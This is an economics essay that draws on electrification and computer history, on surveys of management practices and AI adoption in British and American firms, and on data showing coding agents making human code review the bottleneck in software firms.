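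In 1901 Professor F. B. Crocker of Columbia University summarised manufacturers' reports on electric driving. The manufacturers often reported that output had risen by 20 or 30%, or more, with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These were estimates by firms that had chosen electricity, and nobody had compared those firms with similar ones that had not. Even half the reported gain would have been many times the saving on coal.

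Motors and factory redesign were therefore complements in Milgrom and Roberts's sense, and a firm needed both to get the large gain. A motor in an unchanged factory saved a little fuel, and a firm could do little to change the layout of a factory that depended on shafts.

### The surge of the 1920s

Electric motors provided less than 5% of the capacity for driving machinery in American factories in 1899. Their share reached 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929. Productivity growth rose sharply only in the last of these decades. The table gives David and Wright's figures for growth in total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it.

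| Manufacturing in | Period | Growth in total factor productivity, per year |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1909–1919 | 0.2% |
| United States | 1919–1929 | 5.3% |
| United States | 1929–1937 | just under 2% |
| Japan | 1908–1920 | 2.2% |
| Japan | 1920–1930 | 4.3% |
| Japan | 1930–1938 | 2.2% |
| Britain | before 1914 | 0.6% |
| Britain | 1924–1937 | 1.9% |

The Japanese figures are less certain than the American ones because an older set of estimates shows productivity growing more slowly in the 1920s than in the years before and after.

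The delay had several causes. Owners saw no profit in scrapping steam-age plants that still worked, so they often added motors to the old equipment, which added capital without changing the factory layout. Machine-tool makers had to redesign their products to take a motor. The rates that regional utilities charged for electricity also fell substantially in real terms only after 1914 to 1917. According to Devine, output per unit of capital in American manufacturing fell by about half between 1879 and 1919. In the following decade it rose by about half, and output per hour of work rose by 72%.

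Electrification was only one cause of the surge. David calculated that the growth of electric motor capacity accounted statistically for about half of the acceleration in the 1920s. David and Wright also emphasise a separate change in the labour market. After mass immigration from Europe ended, the hourly wage of industrial workers was 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers raised their hiring standards, and workers changed jobs less often. This more selective and stable workforce suited the new factories, where a breakdown or a careless worker could disrupt a fast and tightly connected process.

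Britain gained less from electric motors than the United States did, although by the end of the 1930s its manufacturers used electric power about as widely as American ones. David and Wright attribute part of the difference to other inputs. American firms had long experience of managing with expensive labour and could recruit from a growing number of high-school graduates, whereas in Britain apprenticeships were declining and no new form of technical schooling replaced them. The comparison is rough, since Britain had also lost export markets and had an overvalued currency in the 1920s.

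Bresnahan and Trajtenberg built a general theory on cases like this one. They describe general-purpose technologies as creating opportunities for further invention rather than providing finished solutions. When the core technology improves, research and development in the industries that use it becomes more productive, an effect they call innovational complementarity. The users' inventions then enlarge the market for the core technology. Neither side collects the full value of what it adds, so both tend to invest too little. The theory explains why complements raise the return on a new technology, but it gives no reason to expect that the people who build the complements will keep the gain.

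### Computers and the reorganisation of work

Organisations also adopted personal computers without changing to suit them. David and Wright describe how large companies in the 1980s often used the computers as terminals for a central mainframe, leaving most of their capacity idle. Staff produced better-looking documents and more reports, but the structure of the work stayed much the same. David and Wright compare this stage to group drive, in which factories added electric motors without changing their layout.

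The best-known statistical evidence on the complements to computers comes from *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor*. Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002) used detailed data on American firms to test whether information technology, a reorganised workplace, and new products and services were complements. If each made the others more worthwhile, firms with more of one should also demand more of the others, and firms that combined them should be more productive than their separate effects would predict. They tested both predictions and found evidence of complementarity among all three.

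The working-paper version, *Information Technology, Workplace Organization and the Demand for Skilled Labor* (Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 1999), is more specific about the organisation that went with IT. Workers had broader responsibilities, firms made more decisions at lower levels, and teams managed themselves. Skilled workers complemented both the technology and the new organisation. Managers in the survey also believed that IT gave workers more autonomy.

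These results are weaker evidence about productivity than people sometimes assume. *Organizational Redesign Information Technologies and Workplace Productivity* points out that the study was mainly about the demand for skilled labour and dealt with productivity only peripherally. Good management could also explain the results of both tests, which is the usual problem with comparing firms.

### Why productivity can fall before it rises

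Building complements also distorts productivity statistics, because official figures include the cost of building intangible capital but mostly leave out the capital itself. Measured productivity therefore dips before it climbs, a pattern that Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the productivity J-curve.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make 100 units of goods a year. It adopts a new technology and, for two years, moves ten workers from production to writing new procedures and training their colleagues. The firm then makes 90 units a year. All 100 workers still count in the statistics, so measured productivity falls by 10%. But the ten workers are building useful intangible capital, and the firm gives up 20 units of goods over the two years to get it.

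From the third year, all 100 workers are back in production, and the new procedures let them make 106 units. Measured productivity is now 6% above its starting point, which overstates the gain because the statistics leave out the intangible capital the workers use. If interest and wear on that capital come to 3 units a year, only the other 3 units are a true gain in efficiency.

| | Before | Years 1 and 2 | From year 3 |
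|---|---|---|---|
| Goods produced per year | 100 | 90 | 106 |
| Intangible capital produced per year | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Measured productivity | 100 | 90 | 106 |
| Productivity with intangible capital counted | 100 | 100 | 103 |

*A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, an earlier paper, models a similar cycle with a partly different cause. Each new general-purpose technology draws investment into complementary inputs. Output and productivity grow slowly or even decline until enough of these inputs exist, and then growth picks up. The slowdown in this model can be real, while the dip in the example above exists only in the statistics. Some of the slowdown during electrification was real, because a factory that added motors but kept its old shafts had more machinery for much the same work.

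A company that builds up its capacity to oversee AI could go through the same dip. The staff who write tests and collect records of failures are a cost from the first day, while the benefit comes later, if it comes at all. Low productivity in the first years is therefore poor evidence for or against investing in oversight. A company that assigns ten workers to pointless paperwork also produces 90 units in those years, and the two companies' output differs only from the third year on.

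David and Wright give a similar warning about the whole analogy. The history of electricity made it reasonable to say in 1990 that it was too early to be disappointed with computers, but it did not mean that a surge had to come or that it would take as long as the last one.

### Who kept the gains

American productivity growth in the 1920s was broad, accelerating in 13 of the 14 main groups of manufacturing industries. The exception, transportation equipment, had already grown unusually fast in the previous decade. David and Wright class the 1920s as "yeast" growth, the economist Arnold Harberger's term for growth that rises everywhere, as opposed to "mushroom" growth, which pops up in odd places.

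Although growth was spread broadly across industries, one leading firm in each industry could still have taken most of the gain. There is less evidence on individual firms, but much of it suggests that rivals could get the complements quite easily.

The best-known new factory layout was Henry Ford's moving assembly line at Highland Park, which reached its full form just before the First World War. Ford deliberately publicised how it worked, and other manufacturers adopted it widely during the 1920s, so any lead his company gained from the layout alone probably lasted about a decade. A more secretive owner might have kept the lead for longer. But David's 1990 paper describes knowledge also spreading among the builders of electric factories, which were many small firms whose skilled staff often changed employers. As a result, no single builder could keep the returns on what it had learned.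 David thought this slowed the spread of the new factories, because builders had less reason to invest in learning.

Power companies also gave some of the expertise away. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company announced that it would lend motors to manufacturers and do the engineering and installation work for free. The company made its money selling electricity, and customers used more when their factories worked well. In Teece's terms, an outside supplier turned a specialised skill into something close to a generic asset. An AI provider could have the same motive to give its customers tools for checking AI output.

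Small firms gained as well as large ones. Steam engines had a high fixed cost, which suited big factories, but a small workshop could buy a small electric motor. In Japanese weaving, electrification improved the rate of return essentially as much for small factories as for large ones. In the Japanese match industry, the formation of the Swedish Match Trust in 1921 drove Japanese matches out of foreign markets, and two large companies were then set to dominate the home market. They failed because many small factories bought German-designed match-making machines and ran them on small electric motors.

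Electricity supply became more concentrated. Large generating stations were cheaper to run per unit of power, and holding companies bought up local utilities and joined them into regional networks. But state governments regulated their rates, which fell in real terms, so manufacturers received at least part of the gain. Workers' pay also rose steeply, in large part because mass immigration had ended, and David and Wright do not estimate how much of the gain from electrification went into wages.

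A complement can also be hard to copy even when no single firm owns it. British manufacturers could buy motors and connect to the national grid, most of which was built between 1929 and 1933, but they could not reproduce the American school system. American manufacturers kept a lead in productivity, and all of them could draw on the schools behind it.

In the early computer industry, controlling a complement failed to protect the makers of dedicated word processors. In the 1970s several companies sold machines made only for word processing and allowed only their own software to run on them. Customers' needs soon outgrew that software, so the restriction made the machines less useful. Personal computers, which could run programs from many suppliers and share the same printers, displaced the dedicated machines fairly quickly in the mid-1980s.

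The word-processor case concerns software for sale. A retailer or bank that writes a system only for its own use is in a stronger position, because rivals cannot buy the system and may not be able to see how it works. The records of past failures that Catalini and colleagues describe are more like such a private system than like a motor or a factory plan. Bresnahan and colleagues measured productivity and the demand for skills, so their results cannot settle whether private systems bring lasting profit. If skilled workers were the scarce complement to computers, they may have received much of the gain as pay.

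### How much of this was oversight

Few of these complements were ways of finding and correcting mistakes. Some gave managers more control over a machine's speed or a worker's pace, but that is different from checking whether the work is right.

| Complement | Did it add monitoring or control? |
|---|---|
| New factory layout | Hardly: it mainly shortened the path of materials |
| A motor on each machine | Yes, over the speed of the machine |
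| "Rationalisation" of European factories | Yes, over the pace and continuity of work |
| Workers with more discretion | No: it moved control from managers to workers |
| Self-managing teams in firms that used IT | No, at least not from above |
| Scanners and data-logging devices | Yes, over stock and the flow of materials |

The last row is the closest match to AI oversight. David and Wright wrote when supermarket scanners and hand-held devices for maintenance crews were spreading. They expected such tools to give firms a precise, up-to-date view of their own operations, which would push firms to redesign their work and so help computers raise productivity. They had no measurements to support this forecast.

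The findings on self-managing teams show that the firms that gained from computers gave their workers more freedom. This is evidence against having a central office supervise everything, but not against all oversight, because a self-managing team can still check its own work and a worker with more authority can stop a process when something looks wrong. The findings leave open whether checking by the people closest to the work raises the return on AI.

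Electrification also reduced the harm from failures without requiring anyone to watch for them. Before electrification, a broken shaft could stop a whole factory. With group drive, a failure stopped only one group of machines, and with unit drive, only one machine. Group drive also removed the need for belt holes in floors and walls, through which fires had spread, so many manufacturers paid lower fire-insurance premiums. A company that uses AI can likewise limit what each system can damage. In the earlier worked example, checking cost more than it saved when a missed error cost less than $125. A firm that contains its errors well enough therefore needs less oversight, which removes some of the advantage held by a competitor with excellent reviewers.

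Motors are a poor guide to AI in one important respect. When a motor fails, it stops turning and the worker beside it notices at once, whereas an AI system that fails may produce a plausible report with a wrong figure in it. Factory owners had little need for people to check whether the electricity had done what they wanted, so the history of electrification could not have shown a large return to that kind of checking, even if AI will need a great deal of it. Steam boilers are a closer comparison because they could look sound until they burst.

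The two histories support the view that a new technology can bring only small gains until firms reorganise around it. They give much less support to the prediction that a few owners of the complement will take most of the gains. Factory layouts spread within about a decade, and suppliers gave engineering help for free. If a few owners do take most of the gains from oversight, the most plausible reason is that records of past failures are private.

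## British firms: monitoring practices and AI use

Electric motors and computers benefited mainly the firms that reorganised their work around them. Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *More than just plug and play*, looked for a similar pattern in Britain's early use of AI. They found that firms that already set targets and tracked their performance were more likely to use AI a few years later. This supports the idea that monitoring and AI go together, but the study did not measure what firms gain from using AI.

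### What the survey measured

The data come from the Management and Expectations Survey, which the Office for National Statistics has run every three years since 2017. It covers firms with at least ten employees outside farming, finance and the public sector. Coyle and colleagues combined 2020 answers on management with 2023 answers on technology for firms that took part both times. AI that a firm bought in 2023 cannot have improved its management in 2020. But the survey first included questions about AI in 2023, so some of the users may have started before 2020.

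Sixteen questions on management give each firm a score from 0 to 1. They cover four areas:

- continuous improvement: whether the firm only reacts to problems or has a regular process for dealing with them in advance
- key performance indicators: how many measures of its own performance the firm tracks, and how often managers and staff review them
- targets: how the firm sets goals, tells staff about them and links them to rewards
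- employment practices: how the firm promotes and trains people and deals with poor performance

Half of the firms said that AI was not applicable to their business, and another 14% answered "don't know". Coyle and colleagues left both groups out of the main analysis, along with firms that had tested AI but did not use it. They compared firms that used AI with firms that thought it applicable but had neither tested nor used it. About a third of these 1,292 firms used AI, while only 9% of the full panel did.

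The main estimate is 0.263, after allowing for a firm's size, age, industry, region and labour productivity. It implies that a firm with a perfect management score would be 26 percentage points more likely to use AI than a firm with a score of zero, though few firms are that far apart. A difference of one standard deviation (a measure of how much firms' scores vary) is 0.163 and goes with about 4 percentage points more AI use among otherwise similar firms, for example 36 in 100 instead of 32.

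The link is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it, but it is weak. In 2020, AI users had an average score of 0.610, and other firms had 0.586. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen user would outscore a randomly chosen non-user only about 54% of the time. The full statistical model, which includes size, industry and region, explains about 2% of the variation in AI use. Models of yes-or-no choices often explain little, so this does not make the link false, but the model leaves out most of the reasons why some firms use AI and others do not.

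Coyle and colleagues also checked the result by matching firms from the top half of the management scores with firms from the bottom half that were similar in size, age, industry, region and productivity. Across four versions of this method, AI use was 5 to 10 percentage points higher in the better-managed firms. Matching is a good check on the form of the statistical model, but it can only account for differences that the survey recorded. For example, an ambitious new director who introduced both targets and AI would produce the same result.

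### Which practices went with AI

Coyle and colleagues also tested the four areas of management one at a time.

| Practice in 2020 | Estimate | Extra AI use for one standard deviation | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance indicators | 0.219 | 4.4 points | Only at the 10% level |
| Targets | 0.165 | 3.5 points | Yes, at the 1% level |
| Continuous improvement | 0.096 | 1.8 points | No |
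| Employment practices | 0.083 | 1.9 points | No |

Coyle and colleagues conclude that monitoring, by which they mean indicators and targets, matters most for AI use. The evidence for targets is fairly strong, but the evidence for indicators is weaker than the size of the estimate suggests. When they account for how many kinds of data analysis a firm uses, the estimate for indicators falls from 0.219 to 0.137 and is no longer significant. The estimate for targets falls only to 0.136 and remains significant. Firms that track many indicators may therefore use AI partly because they already have data and people who can analyse it.

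The ranking of the four practices is also uncertain. The estimates for indicators and continuous improvement differ by 0.12, not much more than the margin of error on either, and Coyle and colleagues do not test whether the difference could be due to chance. In a larger sample that uses management scores from 2023, continuous improvement has the strongest link with AI of the four. Coyle and colleagues suggest that using AI may have led some firms to improve their processes by then. That is possible, but the smaller sample could equally have given a misleading order.

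Multi-site firms that decided on new products only at headquarters were about 6 percentage points less likely to use AI than those with the same management score that let individual sites decide. This fits the earlier finding that firms that gained from computers gave their workers more discretion. Coyle and colleagues suggest that people close to the work are better at spotting uses for AI, while targets and indicators help the firm coordinate what they try. They call this tentative, because a franchise, for example, may leave such decisions to its sites for reasons unrelated to AI.

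### Whether the link is special to AI

To test whether well-managed firms are simply quicker to adopt any technology, Coyle and colleagues repeated the analysis for cloud computing (renting computing power over the internet), robots, specialised software and specialised equipment. Good management was less strongly linked to cloud computing than to AI, and had no significant link with the other three. They conclude that AI makes demands on management that most other technologies do not.

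The result depends heavily on whether firms that called a technology "not applicable" are left out, as in the main analysis, or counted as non-users. The table shows the estimates both ways. The second column gives the share already using each technology among firms that either used it or thought it applicable but had not tried it.

| Technology | Share already using it | Estimate without "not applicable" firms | Estimate with them |
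|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 32% | 0.263 | 0.206 |
| Cloud computing | 93% | 0.115 | 0.299 |
| Robots | 40% | −0.018 (not significant) | 0.065 |
| Specialised software | 93% | 0.008 (not significant) | 0.299 |
| Specialised equipment | 89% | 0.023 (not significant) | 0.163 |

Good management can hardly raise the use of a technology that around nine in ten firms already use, so we can learn little from the lack of a link between management and the use of software and equipment. When the "not applicable" firms are included, management predicts the use of software and cloud computing more strongly than the use of AI.

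It is unclear whether the sample should include firms that say AI is not applicable to them. A scaffolding company may have no use for AI however well it is managed, which is a reason to exclude it. But a poorly managed firm may also say AI is not applicable because nobody there has looked for a use, and excluding that firm hides part of the effect of bad management.

Robots are the fairest comparison with AI because about as many firms used them. Management is not linked to robot use in the narrow sample, and in the wide sample the link is only a third as strong as the link with AI use. This gives some support to the view that AI depends more on management than robots do. But AI was new in 2023, which weakens the comparison, as Coyle and colleagues acknowledge. Firms may need good management to adopt any technology whose uses are still unclear, and the need may fade as suppliers make AI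 easier to use and firms learn from each other.

### From monitoring to oversight

If monitoring raises the return on AI, firms that monitor more should want more AI. Coyle and colleagues found this pattern. Unlike Bresnahan and colleagues in their work on computers, they did not test whether firms that combined monitoring with AI were more productive, and they leave that question to future research. Their study therefore does not show that the return test is met.

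Comparing AI users with non-users would not show whether AI raises productivity either. The firms that used AI in 2023 already had higher average labour productivity in 2020, at £268,800 per worker against £193,500 for the others, so their existing lead could be mistaken for an effect of AI.

A firm can also track its performance without overseeing its AI. For example, a delivery company may review its late parcels every week and never test the AI that plans its routes. Its performance indicators could still help it notice AI errors. In the worked example at the start, a weekly figure for refunds and repairs would have shown managers that something was wrong, though not which outputs to correct. Such indicators are a cheap but imprecise form of oversight, and they work only for errors that show up quickly in the firm's own figures.

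If monitoring makes AI more useful, it should help firms move from testing AI to using it. Coyle and colleagues compared 849 firms that either used AI or had only tested it, and found that management scores did not predict which firms had gone on to use it. Good management seems to be more closely associated with interest in AI than with success in making it work. However, well-run firms may have been better at recognising and stopping failed trials, which would hide a real benefit of monitoring.

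Coyle and colleagues also mention a less welcome explanation, which is that some firms use AI to monitor their staff, for example by tracking how much each person produces. A firm that already watches its workers closely may buy AI for that purpose. Monitoring and AI use would then go together because firms use AI to monitor staff, whether or not they monitor the AI itself.

The study offers little support for the idea that a few firms will take most of the gains. Target-setting and performance indicators are not secret, and Coyle and colleagues recommend training programmes to spread them, which assumes that ordinary firms can learn them. Learning them may take time, since the average firm in the sample scored only 0.49 out of 1 on indicators. The AI users in the sample were not mostly large firms either. Firms with 10 to 19 employees made up 17.5% of users and 12.9% of non-users, while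 firms with 250 or more made up 13.1% and 11.9%. Across British business as a whole, however, large firms do use AI more.

### Factories where AI displaced monitoring

American data come closer to measuring the return. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) used 2021 Census Bureau data to study about 28,500 factories, and also studied about 55,000 manufacturing firms over a longer period. The survey came before ChatGPT, so the AI was mostly machine vision, forecasting and similar tools.

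As in Britain, American factories that gave more attention to indicators and targets used more AI. Factories that tied pay to targets, promoted on performance and quickly moved or dismissed weak performers used less AI. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also reports that a factory's earlier productivity did not predict its use of AI, which makes it less likely that AI went to the factories that were already the most productive.

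The early effect on productivity was negative. A factory one standard deviation higher on an index of AI use had 1.3% lower total factor productivity than a similar factory. A second method gave a loss of 44%, but that estimate applies only to the roughly 3% of the sample whose use of AI depended on whether the manager saw a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle. The size of the loss is therefore very uncertain. Surviving firms that had used AI by 2017 then grew a little faster than others up to 2021. This resembles the J-curve described earlier, but McElheran and colleagues attribute the dip to real disruption, not mainly to how statisticians count intangible capital.

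The losses were concentrated in factories at least 25 years old, where AI displaced some of the existing monitoring. Non-managers reviewed performance indicators less often, and fewer workers knew the production targets. McElheran and colleagues calculate that the decline in structured management explains about half of the lost productivity in these factories. If a factory drops its weekly review when it installs AI, managers may no longer hear about problems that workers notice on the line.

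This is a useful warning for firms that expect AI to replace their old routines, but it does not prove that monitoring and AI are complements. McElheran and colleagues got their figure of one half by multiplying the decline in management practices by the value that other research, including an experiment in Indian factories, had put on those practices. That value applies to factories in general. The calculation shows that losing good monitoring is harmful, but the two are complements only if the loss does more harm to a factory that uses AI than to one that does not.

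The findings on concentration are also mixed. Older businesses suffered most and young firms trying to expand into new markets suffered least, which would favour newcomers. However, by one estimate, labour productivity was about 40% higher in factories whose parent firm used AI elsewhere, an advantage that single-factory firms cannot have.

### Workers and executives

In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed workers in the United States and six European countries. In early 2026, 43% of the American workers and 32% of the European ones used generative AI in their jobs. Workers used it more if their firm managed its staff well, encouraged them to use AI and gave them the tools. Training did not predict use. Differences in the mix of workers, occupations, industries and firm sizes statistically accounted for 55% of the average gap between the United States and the European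 countries. Adding differences in how much employers encouraged AI use raised this share to nearly 100%.

Bick and colleagues find a positive link between employment practices and AI use, whereas the main British analysis found no clear link and the study of American factories found a negative one. One reason may be that Bick and colleagues asked individual workers about tools such as ChatGPT, which an employee can often start using alone, unlike machine vision in a factory. Their index also covers only personnel management, so they could not have found that indicators and targets matter more. All three studies find a link between management practices and AI use, but they differ on which practices are linked to it.

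Bick and colleagues also compared industries. In Europe, AI adoption that was 10 percentage points higher was associated with 2 to 5 percentage points more total productivity growth over periods ending in 2024, and the American figures were similar. The researchers say this does not establish cause. It also does not show whether well-monitored firms gained more than others, because the productivity figures cover whole industries.

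Executives report much smaller effects so far. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives said it had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

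If most firms that use AI see no effect on productivity, AI use is a poor measure of the return on AI. The firms in the British study may have been good at adopting AI but not yet gained from it. Executives may also miss small gains, such as an hour a week that an employee saves and spends on other work. None of these studies tests complementarity properly, which would require tracking the profits of firms with both AI and good monitoring, with only AI, with only good monitoring, and with neither.

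### Company surveys with opposite messages

Companies that sell software and advice have published their own surveys on whether AI governance benefits businesses. Governance here means a company's rules and reviews for AI and data, which are one part of oversight capacity. Two surveys from 2026 seem to contradict each other.

Convertr, which sells software for managing sales leads, surveyed 176 marketing and revenue managers at American companies. Bacudo (2026), in *Documented data governance boosts AI returns, survey finds*, reports that 84% of teams with documented rules for their data met or beat the return they expected from AI, compared with 27% of teams with major gaps or no rules.

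OneTrust, which sells governance software, surveyed 1,200 senior decision-makers at organisations with revenue of at least $100 million. According to EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace*, 96% said governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one AI project in the past year. A third had seen employees use unapproved AI because approved tools or processes did not arrive quickly enough.

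Both results could be true, since a review can delay a project and also improve it. Each result also suits the company that paid for its survey, because a firm worried about poor data may buy Convertr's product and a firm tired of slow reviews may buy OneTrust's.

The 96% figure counts companies where governance slowed at least one AI project, so it doesn't show how often projects are delayed. If every company ran 30 AI projects and governance had a one in ten chance of slowing each one, about 96% of companies would have had at least one slow project, although 90% of all projects went ahead without delay. The figure also doesn't measure what the delays achieved. A review that holds up a faulty system for a month counts as a delay in the survey, even if it saves the company a large loss.

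Convertr at least compared two groups, but the teams chose for themselves whether to document their rules. Suppose documentation has no effect and success depends only on whether a team is well run. Well-run teams meet their target 95% of the time and other teams 16% of the time. If 86% of the teams with documented rules are well run, but only 14% of the teams without them are, the two groups will have success rates of 84% and 27%, as Convertr found.

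Selection would have to be strong to explain the whole gap. But the same managers described both their rules and their results, which could widen it. Managers may remember the rules as clearer than they were if a project succeeded, or blame the data if it failed. The result also depends on what each team expected, so a team that expected little can exceed its expectations with a small gain. The rules covered customer records that go into an AI system, and did not necessarily involve anyone checking its output.

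Companies also do not always follow their own AI rules. EY (2026), the accounting and consulting firm, surveyed 202 senior AI executives and concluded that companies were deploying autonomous AI faster than they could oversee it. EconoTimes reports that 98% of them had formal governance policies, but 47% said their organisation had bypassed its own process for an urgent deployment. Because almost every company had a policy, having one cannot explain why some earn more from AI than others.

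Many companies may not have the records to tell whether overseeing AI increases their own gains from it. In a KPMG survey of more than 1,750 senior leaders, only 28% tracked operating or revenue results linked to what KPMG calls trusted AI. A company with 200 AI projects could learn more by picking 100 at random for a full review and comparing the two groups' profits a year later, including the cost of the reviews and delays.

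## Software firms: coding agents and the capacity to review

Software firms know more than most businesses about what happens to AI output, because their tools record who wrote each change, who checked it and how long it waited. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton used such records from hundreds of firms to follow code from first draft to finished product. They concluded that human review had become the bottleneck.

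### From a request to a release

A change to a program usually begins as an issue, an entry in a tracking system such as Jira that describes a fault to fix or a feature to add. A developer edits a copy of the code and saves the work in small steps called commits. When the change seems ready, the developer opens a pull request, a proposal to add it to the shared main version. Automated tests run on the proposal, and a colleague reads it and approves it or asks for changes. After approval, the developer merges the change into the main version, and the firm later releases it to users. If the change causes problems, someone can revert it, which restores the earlier code.

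AI coding assistants suggest code while a developer works. Coding agents can carry out longer tasks with little supervision, and some open pull requests themselves. Both mostly speed up the early steps of development. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) explains that review used to keep pace because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it. An agent now produces a thousand lines in less time than a person needs to read a paragraph.

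A small increase in proposals can cause a long delay. Suppose a team's reviewers can handle ten pull requests a day and eight arrive. In the simplest model of a queue, where requests arrive at random and some take longer than others, the average time from proposal to approval is

T = 1 / (C − A)

where C is the number the team can review in a day and A is the number that arrive. T is therefore half a day. If agents raise arrivals by 23%, to 9.84 a day, T rises to more than six days. Adding 14% to the team's review capacity brings it back to about 0.64 days. Without agents, the same extra capacity would have saved only a fifth of a day. In this example, review capacity and coding agents are complements, at least when the gain is measured in time.

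### Before and after agents at several hundred firms

Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work, supplied Chen and Stratton's data. The August 2026 version of their paper covers 718 firms and about 300 million events, including code edits, finished issues and calendar entries, from January 2021 to March 2026.

Firms adopted agents at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare the change at each adopter with the change over the same months at firms that had not yet adopted. If finished work rose by 10% at adopters and 8% at the other firms, the estimated effect of agents would be two percentage points. This method assumes that finished work would have grown at the same rate in both groups without agents. Chen and Stratton argue that security checks, legal approval and trials take longer at some firms for reasons unrelated to growth. That is plausible, but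 a firm that expects to write a lot of new code has a reason to speed up its approval.

The November 2026 version of the paper uses data up to August and a somewhat different set of 655 firms. The table compares the two versions.

| Change after a firm adopts agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Review time (in November, from submission to approval) | +49% | +56.1% |
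| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |
| Finished issues | No significant rise, and at most 12% | +13.7%, borderline significant |

The August figures on review come from Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written summary. The November figures come from Woodruff's blog post *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026). Chen and Stratton's own abstract confirms the direction: reviews take longer, involve more comments and lead to revisions more often.

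The update weakens the best-known result, that agents bring more code but no more finished work. It estimates that finished work rose 13.7%, whereas the August version had ruled out a rise of more than 12%. Agents may have improved, firms may have learned to use them, or the change in the sample may explain the difference. Finished work still rose less than a third as much as code. A simple count would miss a shift to larger issues, so in the August version Chen and Stratton also predicted how long an engineer would need for each issue. They found no change in the average.

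The evidence that review is the bottleneck is the delay in review. A small rise in finished work does not prove it, because output could rise that little even if reviewers kept up perfectly. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) puts writing and testing code at roughly 25 to 35% of the work of producing software. If the share is 30% and agents make that part 44% more productive, total output rises by only about 10%, even with no delay in review.

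### Poor drafts or scarce reviewers

Reviews could take longer because agents submit more changes than the available reviewers can handle, or because each change needs more correction. Chen and Stratton's August figures suggest that the quality of the drafts is part of the cause. Reviewers asked for revisions to 13% of pull requests before adoption and about 25% afterwards. Over the same period, the number of pull requests rose from 100 to 123 for a typical firm, indexed to its earlier level. By a rough calculation, the number sent back rose from 13 to about 31, and the number accepted without changes rose from 87 to about 92. Pull requests that needed revision therefore made up about 18 of the increase of 23.

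The pull requests had not grown larger, so size does not explain the extra corrections. Stricter review rules might, because a reviewer who applies a higher standard will send back more work even if the code's quality has not changed. Pipeline Mag describes a junior engineer whose company began to require senior approval for AI-written code after AI-written changes caused outages.

At other firms, reviewers do have more to read. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* reports data from Faros AI, another seller of engineering analytics, on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used a lot of AI merged 98% more pull requests, the average pull request was 154% larger, and reviews took 91% longer. Faros found no improvement in how quickly or reliably whole organisations delivered software.

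The November update separates the time a pull request waits for a reviewer from the time the review takes. According to Woodruff, the wait grew by 59.9% and the review by 58.5%. A shortage of reviewers alone would mainly have lengthened the wait. With 35.7% more pull requests and 58.5% more time on each, firms would need about 115% more review work, but Chen and Stratton estimate that review labour rose by only 43.4%. The comparison exaggerates the shortfall, because the measured review time includes any hours when the reviewer has stopped work, such as overnight. Still, drafts that need more correction seem to have helped create the shortage of reviewers.

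Firms cannot add review capacity by assigning just any programmer. In the November data, people who already knew the code carried out 82.8% of reviews. In one of Chen and Stratton's interviews, a junior engineer described a project where only one senior engineer could approve changes and had time to look at the junior's work about once a week. Idle engineers elsewhere in the company would not have shortened that wait.

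Woodruff had expected firms to approve AI code without reading it, but changed his mind after seeing the update. Reviews had become slower and contained more comments, while bug reports per developer showed no significant change. He describes the review bottleneck as a safeguard working under a heavy load. The number of comments is weak evidence for this, because AI review tools also write comments. According to the August version, these tools wrote 23.3% of all review comments by March 2026. If the 35% rise in comments per pull request includes AI comments, comments by people may have risen by only about 4%. Bug reports also leave out any faults that nobody has noticed yet.

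### An order to double output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity, measured in merged pull requests per engineer, within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after using AI with that of coworkers in the same months, and estimated that AI use multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once, so they could not tell whether AI caused it. They found little sign that developers had split their work into smaller pieces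 to meet the target, and the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines.

Across the company, the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. The share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The table converts these percentages into numbers for every 100 pull requests in early 2025. The row for AI reviews overlaps with the other rows.

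| | Early 2025 | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without a comment | 50 | about 145 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| AI review | 19 | 260 |

People therefore wrote more reviews than before, but nine times as many changes passed without any human review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved twice as many without comment. Woodruff's account of reviewers reading more carefully does not fit this company. One difference may be the company's target, which rewarded merged changes but not careful review.

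Quality did not suddenly drop afterward. Reverts did not become more common as a share of all changes, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change. This is evidence that human review does not strictly limit output, since the company more than doubled its output per developer while people examined a smaller share of it. But He and colleagues had no records of outages or of how hard the code had become to maintain, and those problems could take longer than two weeks to appear.

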